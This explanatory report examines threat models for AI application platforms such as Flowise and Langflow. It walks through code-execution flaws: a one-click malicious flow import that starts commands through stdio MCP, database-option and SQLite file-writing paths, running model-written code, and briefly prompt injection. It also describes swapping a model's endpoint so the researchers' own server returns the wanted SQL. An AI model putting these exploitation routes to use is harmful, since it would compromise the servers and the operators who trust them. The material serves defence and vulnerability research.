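# Lower-Trust Inputs and Code Execution in AI Application Platforms: What Belongs in the Threat Model

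## AI application platforms and the code they run

An AI application platform is server software for building programs around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Users work mostly in a web browser, where they drag blocks onto a canvas, connect them, fill in settings and publish the result as a chatbot or as a service for other programs. Flowise, Langflow and Dify are examples. Apache Airflow, an older program that schedules data-processing jobs, is relevant here because it also runs code that its users supply.

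Letting users run code is convenient, but the danger doesn't come only from the users who have permission to do it. Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* draws a rule from a flaw that the security vendor's researchers had found. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running code of one's choice on a machine over a network.) The 2026 paper argues that once a logged-in user can run code on the server, the threat model has to include any less trusted input that can influence the platform's configuration. A threat model is the defenders' account of who might attack a system, how and why.

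### A support chatbot, node by node

Suppose a shop wants a chatbot to answer its customers. An employee uses the platform to build a flow, which is a saved application made of connected steps, called nodes, and their settings. A model node sends text to a language model and returns the reply. The flow also has a document store with the product manuals and the returns policy. A database node looks up orders, and a tool node lets the model take actions, such as opening a ticket with the warehouse.

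A customer types that her kettle arrived broken. The platform first draws on the document store, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time. *Breaking AI Orchestration, Part 1* (Lahav, 2026), part of a series from the security vendor Rubrik, describes getting around this limit by keeping the documents in a vector database, which finds passages by closeness of meaning. The platform fetches the few documents that best match the question and gives them to the model along with the question. The database node adds the customer's order. The model then writes an answer and may call the tool. Much of what it reads comes from outside the shop, including the customer's message and the kettle manual, which a supplier wrote.

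Configuration is everything that decides what the platform runs and how. It includes the flow, each node's settings, the list of tool servers, the database connection options, and the environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from its surroundings when it starts. Most of this is ordinary data. An editor can export the chatbot as a file and post it online, and a stranger can import it with a few clicks. Obsidian Security points out that Flowise encouraged its users to share flows this way.

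### Who takes part, and who may do what

The deployer installs the platform on a server, sets its environment variables and decides who can reach it over the network. Administrators create accounts and assign roles, which are named sets of permissions. Flow editors build and change the chatbot. The shop's website passes customers' questions to the flow using an API key, a long secret string that a program sends in place of a password, so anyone who holds the key is also a participant. Members of the public chat with the bot, usually without an account.

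Platforms differ considerably in how sharply they separate these people. Dify has four built-in roles: Owner, Admin, Editor, and Normal, which can only use published applications. Flowise also offered roles, but only in its Cloud and Enterprise plans, according to Flowise's *Workspaces*. Public access is easy by design. Anyone who knows a Flowise flow's identifier can run it unless an editor assigns an API key to that flow (Flowise's *Flows* explains how). Langflow can publish a chatbot at a link that needs no login.

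Authentication establishes who someone is. Authorisation settles what that person may do. A platform can be strict about authentication and have next to no authorisation, and Langflow shows how. It comes with roles for viewers, developers and administrators, but Langflow's *Authorization* warns that they take effect only with a separate plugin. Without the plugin Langflow "always allows every action for every authenticated user", even if the deployer has turned the authorisation setting on. (A separate restriction on who may write code arrived late in 2026.)

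A Langflow API key has all the privileges of the user who created it, according to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, so a key that an administrator made for the shop's website has an administrator's privileges. A deployer can also have Langflow check requests against one key in an environment variable, and then everyone who uses that key is a superuser, Langflow's word for an administrator.

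A flaw or feature is post-authentication if only someone who has logged in or holds a valid key can use it. A defender can infer little from the label about how hard it is to get a login or key. For example, anyone who can reach a Langflow server with logins enabled can by default register an account there, although the account stays inactive until a superuser approves it.

### The vocabulary of attack and defence

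A code-execution path is any route, intended or not, by which input to the platform runs as code or as a command on its server. Examples include a code editor in the browser and a bug that lets a chat message reach the system that runs the editor's code. The path's reach is the set of systems, data and credentials that the running code can access. For the chatbot, this includes at least the order database.

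A trust boundary is where requests or data cross from a less trusted part of a system into a more trusted one. The chatbot has an obvious one between the customer's browser and the server, and a more easily overlooked one between a flow editor's account and the server's operating system. In this report, "boundary" on its own means a control that enforces a trust boundary: an authorisation check, isolation of the running code, or informed approval by a person. A filter is a weaker measure that inspects an input and either rejects forms known to be bad (a denylist) or accepts only known forms (an allowlist).

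A person, request, file or piece of data is a lower-trust input if the platform's operators trust it less than the role meant to use the code-execution path. If only administrators should run code, then an editor's settings, the customer's question and the supplier's manual are all lower-trust. Such an input influences configuration if changing it can change what the platform runs. The broken-kettle message normally changes only the chatbot's answer, but it would influence configuration if some wording of it could change which program the tool node starts.

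Prompt injection is one way that text can influence an AI application. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and it sometimes follows an instruction in the data that it should have ignored. That instruction might be in a chat message or deep in a manual retrieved from the document store.

Publicly known flaws have CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers, which consist of a year and a number. Most also have a severity score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), published with abbreviations for the assumptions behind it. The most relevant one here is PR, for privileges required. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026), an entry on Langflow in a public database of open-source flaws, lists a score of 9.6 and a PR value of N (none), meaning the attacker needs no account. OSV's *CVE-2026-56268* (2026), on Flowise, lists a score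 of 5.3 and a PR value of L (low), because the attacker must hold a valid API key. The login requirement explains only part of the gap, since the Langflow flaw allows code execution while the Flowise flaw leaks information, and the two scores come from different versions of the scale. Published scores also rate a flaw in general and don't account for what a particular organization has connected to its server.

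### Why the platforms run code at all

The simplest reason these platforms let users write code is that ready-made nodes cannot handle every task. The shop's database may return dates in a format that the next node cannot read, and three lines of Python fix that faster than a request to the platform's developers. Dify has a Code node that takes Python or JavaScript, and recommends it for processing that the preset nodes cannot handle. Langflow also lets users write whole components in Python. Langflow's *Security* describes the product as "an IDE and code execution platform" (an IDE is a programmer's editor) and says that code written in it has full access to the server process, the file system and the network.

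Platforms also run code to analyze data. A manager might ask the chatbot which products customers returned most often last month. A language model is unreliable at counting on its own, but it can write a short program to do the counting, which the platform can then run. Some Langflow components run model-written code in this way. Nobody on the staff sees such code before it runs.

Where the code runs matters a great deal. According to its documentation, Dify runs the code in its Code node in a sandbox, a separate container that isolates the code from the host machine and the platform's other services. Langflow compiles and runs custom components inside its own server process.

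The third reason is local tools. With these, the platform may run a program even though no one has typed any code.

### How stdio MCP starts a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. In their July 2026 release announcement, its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application that uses a tool is the client, and the program that provides the tool is the server. Despite the name, the server may be a small program on the same machine as the client. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists two standard ways for the client and server to communicate. Under Streamable HTTP, the client sends web requests to a tool server that is already running somewhere. Under stdio, short for standard input and output, the client starts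 the tool server itself.

The steps, following the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) and Obsidian Security's account of the configuration, are these:

1. Someone writes a configuration that names a command, its arguments and any environment variables. For a tool that reads files, the arguments would include the folder that it may open.
2. The client starts that command as a child process, a program running under the client on the same machine.
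3. The client writes a request to the process's standard input, as one line of structured text. The process writes its reply to standard output, again as one line.
4. When the client has finished, it closes the input and waits for the process to exit, and if necessary forces it to stop. If the process dies unexpectedly, the client should start it again.

The program starts before the first message is sent, which matters for security because a program unrelated to MCP will start just as a real tool server would. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed the opening handshake between client and server, but this made no difference to the risk because the handshake also came after the launch.

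All of this is deliberate. As Obsidian Security acknowledges, many tools are meant to work with local resources such as files, code repositories, browsers or a developer's own credentials. A local process also needs no open network port or login of its own. On a laptop this arrangement is reasonable, because the person who writes the configuration could have typed the same command into a terminal. On a platform, however, the client is the platform's server, and the person who writes the configuration may be someone who can edit flows but has no other access to that machine.

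### From one laptop to a shared server

The platforms reached this position gradually. Early installation instructions for Flowise had the user start it with a single command and open it at an address on the same computer. A username and password were optional. Langflow's history is similar. It added custom components in version 0.4, announcing that the limits on what users could build were "probably gone". It added login in version 0.5, but Langflow's *Sign up and Sign in* gives automatic login as the default, which lets anyone who can reach the server act as the superuser.

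The official packages kept that default until Langflow released version 1.13 on 22 October 2026. According to the Langflow release notes, that version requires a password unless the deployer decides otherwise. But in late November, Langflow's *Block custom components* still warned that in a deployment with several accounts, "every regular user effectively has code execution on the host" unless the deployer restricts it. Version 1.13.2 reversed this. A later edition of *Block custom components* states that only superusers may now write component code by default, on both existing and new installations, though a deployer can restore the old behaviour with one setting.

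In *How AI orchestration platforms ship RCE by design* (2026), Peyton Kennedy of the security vendor Endor Labs argues that the whole field inherited an assumption from single-user tools, namely that anyone who can touch a workflow may run code on the host. Kennedy audited seven platforms, including Flowise, Langflow, Dify and Airflow, documented fourteen findings, and attributes the assumption to all seven. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has an interest in such a broad claim. Dify's separate sandbox also fits the claim poorly, although Kennedy's findings do include a sandbox escape. For Langflow, the developers' own documentation supports the claim.

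### The platforms at the end of 2026

Langflow and Dify remain in active use, and Langflow is becoming software for organisations, with audit logs and protection for flows that several people edit at once. Other visual builders are in decline. Mente Digital's *OpenAI cerrará Agent Builder* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that it would close Agent Builder, its visual tool for AI workflows, on 30 November 2026.

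The Flowise team has ended the project. Its farewell notice explained that developers were turning to coding agents such as Claude Code for complex work, where drag-and-drop flows quickly reached their limits (Flowise, 2026). The team stopped developing the software and accepting contributions in late July. The notice set 10 August for archiving the code repository, locking issue reports and marking the installation packages as deprecated, and 31 August for the end of life. The code stays public under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the team encouraged users to maintain their own copies.

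Flowise had more than 52,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of developers' interest, and existing installations can keep running after an end-of-life notice. Anyone who still runs one has to find and fix its flaws alone or trust whoever maintains a copy of the code.

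## The principle and the argument for it

Obsidian Security argued on 28 May 2026 that once there is a way to run code after logging in, the threat model has to cover "any lower-trust input that can influence configuration". An attacker doesn't need to log in if something the attacker wrote can reach the configuration through someone who has. The threat from a post-authentication flaw therefore extends beyond malicious employees and stolen passwords.

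The sentence comes from their description of CVE-2026-40933, a flaw in how Flowise handles MCP tool servers. In the version of the attack that prompted the sentence, the attacker has no account and the victim does almost nothing.

### One click in Flowise

On 6 March 2025, Flowise added a Custom MCP node, which lets users enter the configuration of a tool server. With the stdio transport, the Flowise server runs the configured command without a sandbox and with all its own operating-system privileges. Anyone who can edit a flow can therefore start programs on the server. According to an advisory from the security firm VulnCheck, an account of any role was enough to do this in Flowise versions before 3.1.2, as was API access that covered viewing and updating flows.

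When someone exports a flow with a Custom MCP node, the exported file includes the node's command. So someone who posts a useful-looking flow online can write tool-server configuration for every server where a user imports it. The command is one setting in one node, so an importer could easily overlook it.

The command may run before the importer has a chance to inspect the flow. The Custom MCP node has an "Available Actions" drop-down menu that lists the tools the configured server offers. When the imported flow appears on the canvas, the browser requests that list from the Flowise server. The Flowise server has to get it from the tool server, and under stdio it must first start the tool server by running the command. This happens before the importer has saved or run the flow, and without any request for approval. Obsidian's researchers tried this on Flowise 3.1.2, the latest release at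 the time, and their imported file gave them a remote command line on the server.

The flaw had already been disclosed in April, along with several others in software that relies on MCP, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploit Code Published for Critical Flowise RCE Vulnerability*. OSV's *CVE-2026-40933* (2026) lists it as fixed in version 3.1.0, but that fix only tightened a filter on the tool-server settings, and Obsidian's test file bypassed the filter in 3.1.2. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has since recorded in *CVE-2026-69263* (2026) that version 3.1.3 closed the particular gap the test had used. Obsidian's warning that the latest version remains exposed is therefore out of date for that gap. The repair INCIBE describes again changes the filter and does not affect when the menu requests its list.

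OSV gives the flaw a severity of 9.9 out of 10, assuming an attacker who has an ordinary account and needs no help from anyone else. In the import attack, the attacker has no account but needs an account holder to click. Changing only those two values in the CVSS formula gives 9.6, so requiring a login affects the score about as much as requiring one click.

### The argument in three premises

Obsidian also offers a rule of thumb for deciding when stdio MCP amounts to a vulnerability. It does so when a less trusted person or file can influence which process a more trusted environment starts, and no authorisation check, isolation or explicit approval prevents this. Together with the principle, the rule gives an argument with three premises:

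1. Some role can make the server run code by changing its configuration.
2. Part of that configuration comes from a source that the operators trust less than they trust the role.
3. No boundary lies between the source and the running code.

Therefore the source can run code with the server's privileges.

The conclusion follows only if the "part" in the second premise decides what runs. A stranger who can change only the chatbot's greeting gains no control over that. A harder case is a customer whose message decides whether the shop's chatbot starts the warehouse tool or the refund tool, both of which an administrator has approved. The message influences what runs, and the wrong choice might cost the shop money, but the customer isn't running her own code. The conclusion fully holds only if the source can supply the command or the code, as the author of an imported Flowise file could.

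Obsidian's principle depends on only the first two premises. If both hold for an input, that input belongs in the threat model, and the defenders have to check whether the third holds as well. If it does, they have found a vulnerability.

### Where each premise fails

All three premises are true of the import attack on a self-hosted Flowise server with default settings, but a small change to the situation can make any one of them false.

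The first fails on Flowise Cloud, the company's hosted version, where stdio MCP was off. A user there could import the same file and see the same node and menu, but no command would start. Deployers who run their own servers can get the same result by setting `CUSTOM_MCP_PROTOCOL=sse`, which limits the node to tool servers reached over the web. Obsidian considers this the most effective mitigation for anyone who can do without stdio. However, it closes only this path, and a platform may have other ways of running code after login, each of which needs its own test.

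The second premise is false when a developer writes a tool server's configuration on her own laptop, because she is both its source and its intended user. The premise is true if she copies the configuration from a stranger's forum post onto the same laptop, because someone else wrote it.

An employee who types a hostile command into the node herself is a less clear case. The second premise may or may not be true of her, depending on whether the operators meant people in her role to run code, and vendors disagree about that.

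The third premise was true of the Flowise import. The importer had permission to edit flows, so no authorisation check stopped them. Nothing isolated the process, and nobody was asked to approve it. Claude Code, by contrast, runs a project's hooks only after the user has marked the project as trusted. Hooks are commands that the program runs at set moments, and a stranger may have written the project files that define them. According to Obsidian, nobody treats running these hooks as a vulnerability, because the user explicitly chose to trust the project. Obsidian adds that vendors and users therefore share responsibility for the boundary. Vendors have to make the risk clear, and users have to understand what they are agreeing to.

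LiteLLM, a gateway through which an organisation's programs reach language models, shows a different way to make the third premise false. Holders of low-privilege keys could use a path that ran commands on the server. The developers kept the path but restricted it to administrators.

The same fix would probably have protected Flowise only in part. If only administrators could configure tool servers, an ordinary editor who imported the hostile file would presumably get an error message. An administrator who imported it would still start the command, because the check depends on the permissions of the person importing the file. Premise 3 therefore has to be tested separately for each input, since a control that blocks an editor's own settings may not block a stranger's file when an administrator imports it.

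The remedies in a 2025 advisory can be sorted the same way. *Flowise has unsandboxed remote code execution via Custom MCP*, a copy of the advisory published by the security vendor Corgea, credits the discovery to Assaf Levkovich of JFrog, another vendor. It proposes letting only administrators configure Custom MCP, switching the feature off by default with a clear disclaimer, or running the tool servers in a sandbox. Switching the feature off makes premise 1 false, and the other two remedies are boundaries. Only the sandbox would help an administrator who turns the feature on and then imports a stranger's malicious file. The stranger would still choose the command, but it would run without the server's privileges.

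### Hardy's confused deputy

This kind of reasoning is about half a century old. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a system directory. Customers ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record statistics on which language features people used. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

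Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one to use when it called the operating system to open a file. This makes it a confused deputy, a program that mistakenly uses its own authority on someone else's behalf.

Checking the file name wouldn't have solved the problem. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have had a legitimate reason to write to the compiler's directory. The billing file wasn't the only sensitive file in that directory, and someone would have had to revise the check whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare's rules for opening a file became so complicated that the last version Hardy wrote down needed fourteen logical operators.

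Hardy's solution is the capability, a token that identifies a thing and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would hand over a capability for the debugging output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not hand one over. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from another security vendor, recommends the same remedy for AI agents.

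The Flowise server is in the compiler's position because it uses its own authority to run a command named in a stranger's file. Hardy's story also explains the word "once" in Obsidian's sentence. He insists that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff granted the licence for an unrelated purpose. Importing files may likewise be harmless for years, until somebody adds a node that starts programs. Every imported file then becomes a possible source of commands, even though nobody has changed the import code.

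The comparison is imperfect because Tymshare never intended the compiler to put a customer's output in the billing file, whereas Flowise did intend its server to run commands from a flow's settings. The problem was who wrote those settings. Hardy mentions a related problem that fits this part of the case better, the Trojan horse, in which a program abuses the authority of the person who runs it. A hostile flow file involves both problems. It first uses the importer's permission to configure a tool server, as a Trojan horse would, and the server then runs the file's commands with operating-system privileges that the importer may never have had.

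### Biba's integrity levels

Hardy describes one program that went wrong, but Kenneth Biba had already worked out general rules for preventing less trusted programs from corrupting more trusted ones. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force, distinguishes direct from indirect sabotage. Direct sabotage means changing a protected file or program. In indirect sabotage, the victim uses data or a procedure that someone malicious has prepared. Biba compares the first to a knife attack and the second to poisoning someone's food. In Flowise, an employee who enters a hostile command is attempting direct sabotage, and a stranger who posts a hostile flow online is attempting indirect sabotage. Indirect sabotage is harder to defend against, because at each access the system has to know where the information first came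 from and how it got there.

In the formal model, subjects are active things such as running programs, and objects are passive things such as files. Each has an integrity level, written il. Subjects can observe objects, modify them, or invoke other subjects. Biba treats executing a file as a way of observing it, because a program executes a file by reading instructions from it. On this view, the Flowise server observes a flow's configuration when it starts the command written there.

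The best-known of his policies, strict integrity, has three rules:

- Subject s may observe object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- Subject s may modify object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).
- Subject s₁ may invoke subject s₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

The first two rules ensure that information never moves to a higher level. Suppose a subject s reads object o₁ and then writes to object o₂. The first rule requires il(s) ≤ il(o₁) and the second requires il(o₂) ≤ il(s), so il(o₂) ≤ il(o₁). The same reasoning applies to a chain of reads and writes of any length. If the Flowise server has a high level and the stranger's file a low one, the first rule forbids the server to act on the file.

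Biba also describes less strict policies. Under the low-water mark policy, the server could read the file, but its level would immediately drop to the lower of its own and the file's, min(il(s), il(o)), and it could no longer modify anything above that level. The effect is a little like moving the work into a sandbox. Biba thought this policy worked badly in practice because a program could lose access to files it needed by reading the wrong thing, and only a restart would restore that access. The ring policy lets a subject observe anything and restricts only what it modifies or invokes, which leaves each program responsible for checking what it reads. Flowise's approach was closest to the ring policy, and it used a filter to do the checking.

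Biba offers three ways to treat a stranger's file: refuse it, use it with reduced privileges, or accept it and check it. But his rules are much too broad for an AI platform, because "observation" in his sense includes any reading that can affect what the reader does next. Under strict integrity, a highly trusted server couldn't read a customer's message at all, so a shop's chatbot couldn't answer customers' questions. Obsidian's principle covers only the inputs that can change what the platform runs. Biba also assumes that someone outside the system has given every subject and object the right level, but a flow file from the internet comes without one.

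### Denning's information flow

Both Biba and Obsidian rely on the idea that one thing can affect another through intermediate steps. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) had made this idea precise the year before Biba's report. Dorothy Denning defined a flow from class A to class B as any case in which the value of something in B depends on information from A. (These flows are movements of information, not the flows that people build in Flowise.) She complained that most access controls governed immediate access to an object and ignored the paths that information could take afterwards. Flowise had the same problem in 2026. It could establish that the importer was allowed to edit flows, but that did not establish who had written the file.

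Denning requires the permitted flows to be transitive. If a policy allows information to go from A to B and from B to C, it must also allow A to C, since otherwise anyone could get around the prohibition by going through B. For a platform, this means intermediate copies don't make an input safe. If an employee imports a stranger's flow file and saves it as a company template, and a colleague builds the support chatbot from that template a month later, the stranger's file is still an input to the chatbot's configuration.

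She also describes implicit flows, in which one value affects another without being copied. Suppose b starts as 1 and a program sets it to 0 if a is 0. Anyone who sees b at the end knows whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. The customer whose message determines which tool starts has this kind of influence. None of the customer's words appear in the command that starts the tool, so a defender who searched the commands for customers' text would miss the influence.

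Denning's model keeps confidential information from reaching people without clearance, whereas the principle concerns movement in the other direction, from a less trusted source into a more trusted place. This difference is minor, since Biba describes his strict policy as the dual of the military secrecy rules. A more important difference is that Denning deliberately left out the right to execute code. Her model can trace a stranger's file as far as the configuration, but access control determines whether the server may then start the program. Also, transitivity in her model is a rule about what a policy permits, but actual influence can stop partway, for example if the platform discards the file's command and substitutes a fixed one. Still, it is reasonable to presume that influence continues until someone can point to the step that stops it.

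### Does this put everything in scope?

An administrator might object that the principle is useless. Customers' messages, suppliers' manuals, order records and flow files all reach the platform. If influence can be indirect and implicit, almost anything might affect the configuration, and a threat model that contains everything doesn't help anyone decide what to do first.

But saying that an input is in scope doesn't say how urgent it is. Two flaws in Custom MCP illustrate the difference. In both, a logged-in user of a Flowise version before 3.1.3 could run code by supplying environment variables that the filter should have rejected. OSV's *CVE-2026-73601* (2026) lists a severity of 9.0 for one of them. VulnCheck's advisory on the other Flowise flaw gives it only 2.3 on the same version of the scale, partly because the attack works only on Windows and is harder to carry out. Both belong in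 the threat model, and most organisations would sensibly deal with the first one first. (VulnCheck's low score also assumes little damage, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of an attacker running arbitrary code, so the reasons behind a score deserve a look too.)

Attackers' current activity matters at least as much. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 1 September that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768, which lets them run Python code on a Langflow server without logging in. An older Langflow flaw, also usable without a login, has been in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities since 5 May 2025. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) reproduces the entry, which set a three-week deadline for acting on it. A defender who finds one of these flaws on a server, along with an import feature like Flowise's,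 should start with the Langflow flaw because it needs no login and attackers already use it, but should keep the import feature on the list of issues to address.

An input can also come off the list, usually because the third premise no longer holds. If all tool servers run in a sandbox that holds no credentials and can't reach the company's systems, flow files and editors' settings can no longer be used to run code with the server's privileges. The sandbox then has to be checked instead. One boundary can cover many inputs, so the work doesn't have to grow with the number of inputs. Turning off stdio MCP has a similar effect by making the first premise false. A complaint about a broken kettle never goes on the list if it can change only the chatbot's answer.

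The objection still has some force here, because that proviso can be hard to establish when a language model sits between the message and the tools. Some wording of the complaint might change a tool's settings. Denning faced a more abstract version of this difficulty. She cites a proof by Michael Harrison and colleagues that, for a very general kind of access-control system, it may be undecidable whether a right to use some object will leak to a given program, meaning that no procedure can answer the question correctly in every case. Denning thought the result was mainly of theoretical interest, and she responded by looking for restrictions that would make the question easy to answer. The same approach suits an AI platform. A defender who can't show that every possible message is harmless can fix the tool's command and arguments in advance, so that no message can change them.

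## What counts as a code-execution path after login

The argument's first premise is that some role can make the server run code by changing its configuration. A defender can check the obvious places, such as a box labelled "Code", in a few minutes, but others are much harder to spot. In 2026, for example, researchers got Flowise to run their code through its database connection settings.

A code-execution path begins where someone gives the platform input, such as a setting, a file or a chat message. The platform stores, copies or rewrites that input, and then an operation on the server treats it as instructions. Security researchers call the starting point the source and the final operation the sink. Typical sinks include Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, and any call that passes text to the operating system's command line.

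A code-execution path exists only if a user's input becomes part of the instructions that run, so triggering code that an editor wrote doesn't count. A sandboxed path still counts, because the code runs and the sandbox limits its reach only while the sandbox works. A path can also span several features. One request may upload a file, another may name that file in a setting, and a third may cause the server to load it, even though no single request looks like code execution.

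"After login" can also be ambiguous, because one person may log in to set up a path that another can use without an account. *Hacking your life with AI can get you hacked* (Kennedy, 2026) describes an attack through Flowise's CSV Agent, a node that answers questions about a data file. An editor had to add the node to a flow, but then someone without an account could run code by sending the flow a message. Defenders therefore need to know both who can create each path and who can send input to it.

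### Code features, commands, templates and model output

The most visible paths are the features a vendor documents as places to write code, such as Dify's Code node and Langflow's custom components. Flowise also had a function node that took JavaScript. A defender can list these features from the manual, but may not learn from it exactly when the code runs. One technique in Kennedy's collection relies on a platform executing a user's code while validating it, so the user never has to press "run".

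Other paths start from configuration that names a command, as with stdio MCP, or from a command that the platform assembles with the user's text inside it. In Activepieces, an automation platform, the name a user gave to a code step became part of the command that built the step. The command line may interpret characters in such a name as a further instruction.

Templates and expressions can also let users run code. A template is text with gaps that a program fills in. Many template systems also evaluate expressions inside the gaps, so a template's author may be writing code, perhaps without knowing it. Even a harmless template becomes dangerous if the platform runs the completed text as a shell command, as Airflow does when a job's author includes values supplied at run time in the command. NocoBase, a tool for building business applications, evaluated expressions that its users wrote. Kennedy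 found that any logged-in member could use such an expression to reach the database, and from there run a command on the database's host.

The last of these sources is the language model. Langflow's Smart Transform node prompts a model to write a one-line Python function that changes some data as the user describes. Langflow then ran the function after checking only that the text began with "lambda", as such functions do, and contained a colon. This check is a reasonable way to catch replies that aren't functions, such as apologies, but it doesn't stop harmful functions. Kennedy used a single chat message to run a command on the host.

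Kennedy's rule for such cases is that a model's output equals user input. This is the right assumption for a defender, because anyone who can influence the prompt has some control over the output. The rule is slightly too strong, since a model may refuse or misunderstand a request.

### Six paths in Flowise

Configuration can also lead to code execution without containing any code or naming any command. *Cruising for Shells in Flowise* (Jahnke, Alex and Jia, 2026) describes six code-execution paths that the three researchers, who work for the security firm elttam, found in versions 3.1.1 and 3.1.2. Three were new variants of flaws that Flowise had already tried to fix, involving the CSV Agent, the JavaScript sandbox and the environment variables of MCP tool servers. The other three went through database settings and had no documented predecessors.

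Several Flowise nodes connect to a database through TypeORM, a JavaScript library for storing and retrieving data. These nodes had a free-form field for additional configuration, and Flowise passed whatever an editor typed there to TypeORM. Most connection options, such as a time limit, are harmless. But `entities`, `migrations` and `subscribers`, which programmers use for table descriptions, scripts that change the database's structure, and code that reacts to changes in the data, can contain paths to JavaScript files. TypeORM runs the code in those files when it loads them.

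This is safe in an ordinary program, where the same programmer writes the options and the files. In Flowise, an editor only needed to get a file onto the server, and the document store allowed that. It was meant for documents such as product manuals, but it also accepted JavaScript files and saved them in a folder whose location a logged-in user could work out from the server's replies. An editor could upload a file, name it in the connection options and have the library run it. Someone who reviewed only the upload feature or only the database node could easily have missed the problem.

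Flowise responded by rejecting the dangerous options by name. Jahnke and colleagues point out that the path could reopen if a later version of TypeORM adds another dangerous option.

The other two database findings depend on where the platform writes a file. SQLite is a database system that keeps an entire database in one file and creates the file if it doesn't exist. Flowise's SQL Database Chain node, which lets a language model query a database, accepted any path for the SQLite file. The official Docker image, which packages Flowise with the programs it needs, also ran everything as root, the account with full rights over the system. An editor could therefore create a database file in any folder.

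This database file was hard to turn into running code because the SQLite driver would not overwrite other kinds of file, and every new database began with a fixed header and had no permission to run. But the researchers found a program in the Docker image that would read the file as a script. A Flowise web-scraping node starts the Chromium browser, whose launch script reads every settings file in a particular folder as a list of shell commands. Table names appear as plain text inside a SQLite file, so with a carefully chosen table name and the file in that folder, the shell would run the researchers' command the next time a flow started the browser.

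The SQL Database Chain node also relied on a language model to write the SQL (the database's command language) that created the table, and a model might refuse to write something harmful. But an editor could also change the model's address, so the researchers replaced it with the address of their own server, which returned exactly the SQL they wanted.

The second file-writing path went through the SQLite Record Manager, a node that tracks which documents a flow has already processed. Here the developers had chosen a safe path for the file, but Flowise put the connection options together in this order:

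```js
{
    database,                     // the safe default path
    ...additionalConfiguration,   // whatever the editor typed
    type: 'sqlite'
}
```

When the same name occurs twice in such a list, JavaScript keeps the later value, so an editor could replace the safe path by typing a `database` entry into the free-form field. The editor couldn't replace the type this way, because that line comes after the editor's settings. Swapping the first two lines would have protected the path too, but it would still have let through any option the developers hadn't set. The contents of the file were harder to control in this node, because Flowise wrote the SQL itself and allowed only letters, digits and underscores in table names. The researchers got around this with another setting that also ended up in the file.

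Flowise then restricted SQLite files to its own data folder and any database folder the deployer had configured. Jahnke and colleagues found no way around this restriction in the Record Manager, but they did find a way around the patch for the SQL Database Chain. They withheld the details because Flowise had postponed a fix. When they published on 3 August 2026, there was still no fix and development had stopped, so it is safest to assume that the path is open wherever that node still runs.

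### Fourteen findings on seven platforms

Kennedy's study for Endor Labs, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, suggests that unusual carelessness in the Flowise project does not explain all this. The study covers Flowise, Langflow, Dify, Airflow, NocoBase, Activepieces and the workflow platform Kestra.

Kennedy arranges the findings on a scale from accidental to intentional. At the accidental end, NocoBase had three defences around its expression evaluator, but the code meant to switch one of them on was disabled, with a reminder to deal with it later. Next come Flowise and Langflow, which ran a model's output as code, and then Dify and Activepieces, which had real sandboxes but let some code run before they took effect. At the intentional end are Kestra and Airflow, whose vendors see running users' scripts as the purpose of the product. A path's place on the scale is a poor guide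 to how dangerous it is. The most severe NocoBase finding scores 9.9 out of 10, and both Kestra findings score 9.8.

Kennedy also sees five recurring patterns:

- Developers add features faster than anyone can review them.
- Platforms run a model's output as code.
- Sandboxes take effect too late.
- Vendors design for trusted users, but other people can trigger the workflows.
- Documentation teaches unsafe methods. Airflow's beginner's guide used one as its main example, while another page told readers never to do it.

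The vendors disagreed about whether they had anything to fix. The table gives their responses as Kennedy reported them on 18 August 2026.

| Platform | Findings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| NocoBase | 4 | Fixed all four |
| Langflow | 3 | Fixed the Smart Transform flaw; Kennedy could not tell whether fixes for the other two had shipped |
| Activepieces | 2 | Fixed both |
| Kestra | 2 | Closed both as intended behaviour and recommended running tasks in containers |
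| Flowise | 1 | Removed the affected nodes, then ended the project |
| Dify | 1 | Closed it as working as designed |
| Airflow | 1 | Changed the documentation but not the code |

Airflow's security team also closed the report at first, but accepted it after Kennedy pointed out the contradiction in the documentation. They still disagree on severity: Kennedy scores it 8.8, or high, while the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees Airflow, rates it low. Kennedy accepts most of the vendors' argument that running scripts is the product's purpose and that securing the deployment is the operator's job.

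Eleven of the fourteen findings are code-execution paths in the sense used here, counting the NocoBase flaw that leads to code execution on the database's host. Of the other three, one is a NocoBase flaw that runs code in another user's browser, and two let an attacker alter database queries. These three are serious, but an attacker can't use them to run code on the platform's server without finding a further step.

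The study also can't show how common such paths are. Kennedy chose seven well-known platforms and looked for serious flaws in them, so the results are not a random sample. The counts for individual platforms are also weak evidence of how many flaws each one has. Kennedy lists one finding for Flowise, while Jahnke and colleagues found six in two releases of it that year. The difference probably reflects where the researchers spent their time.

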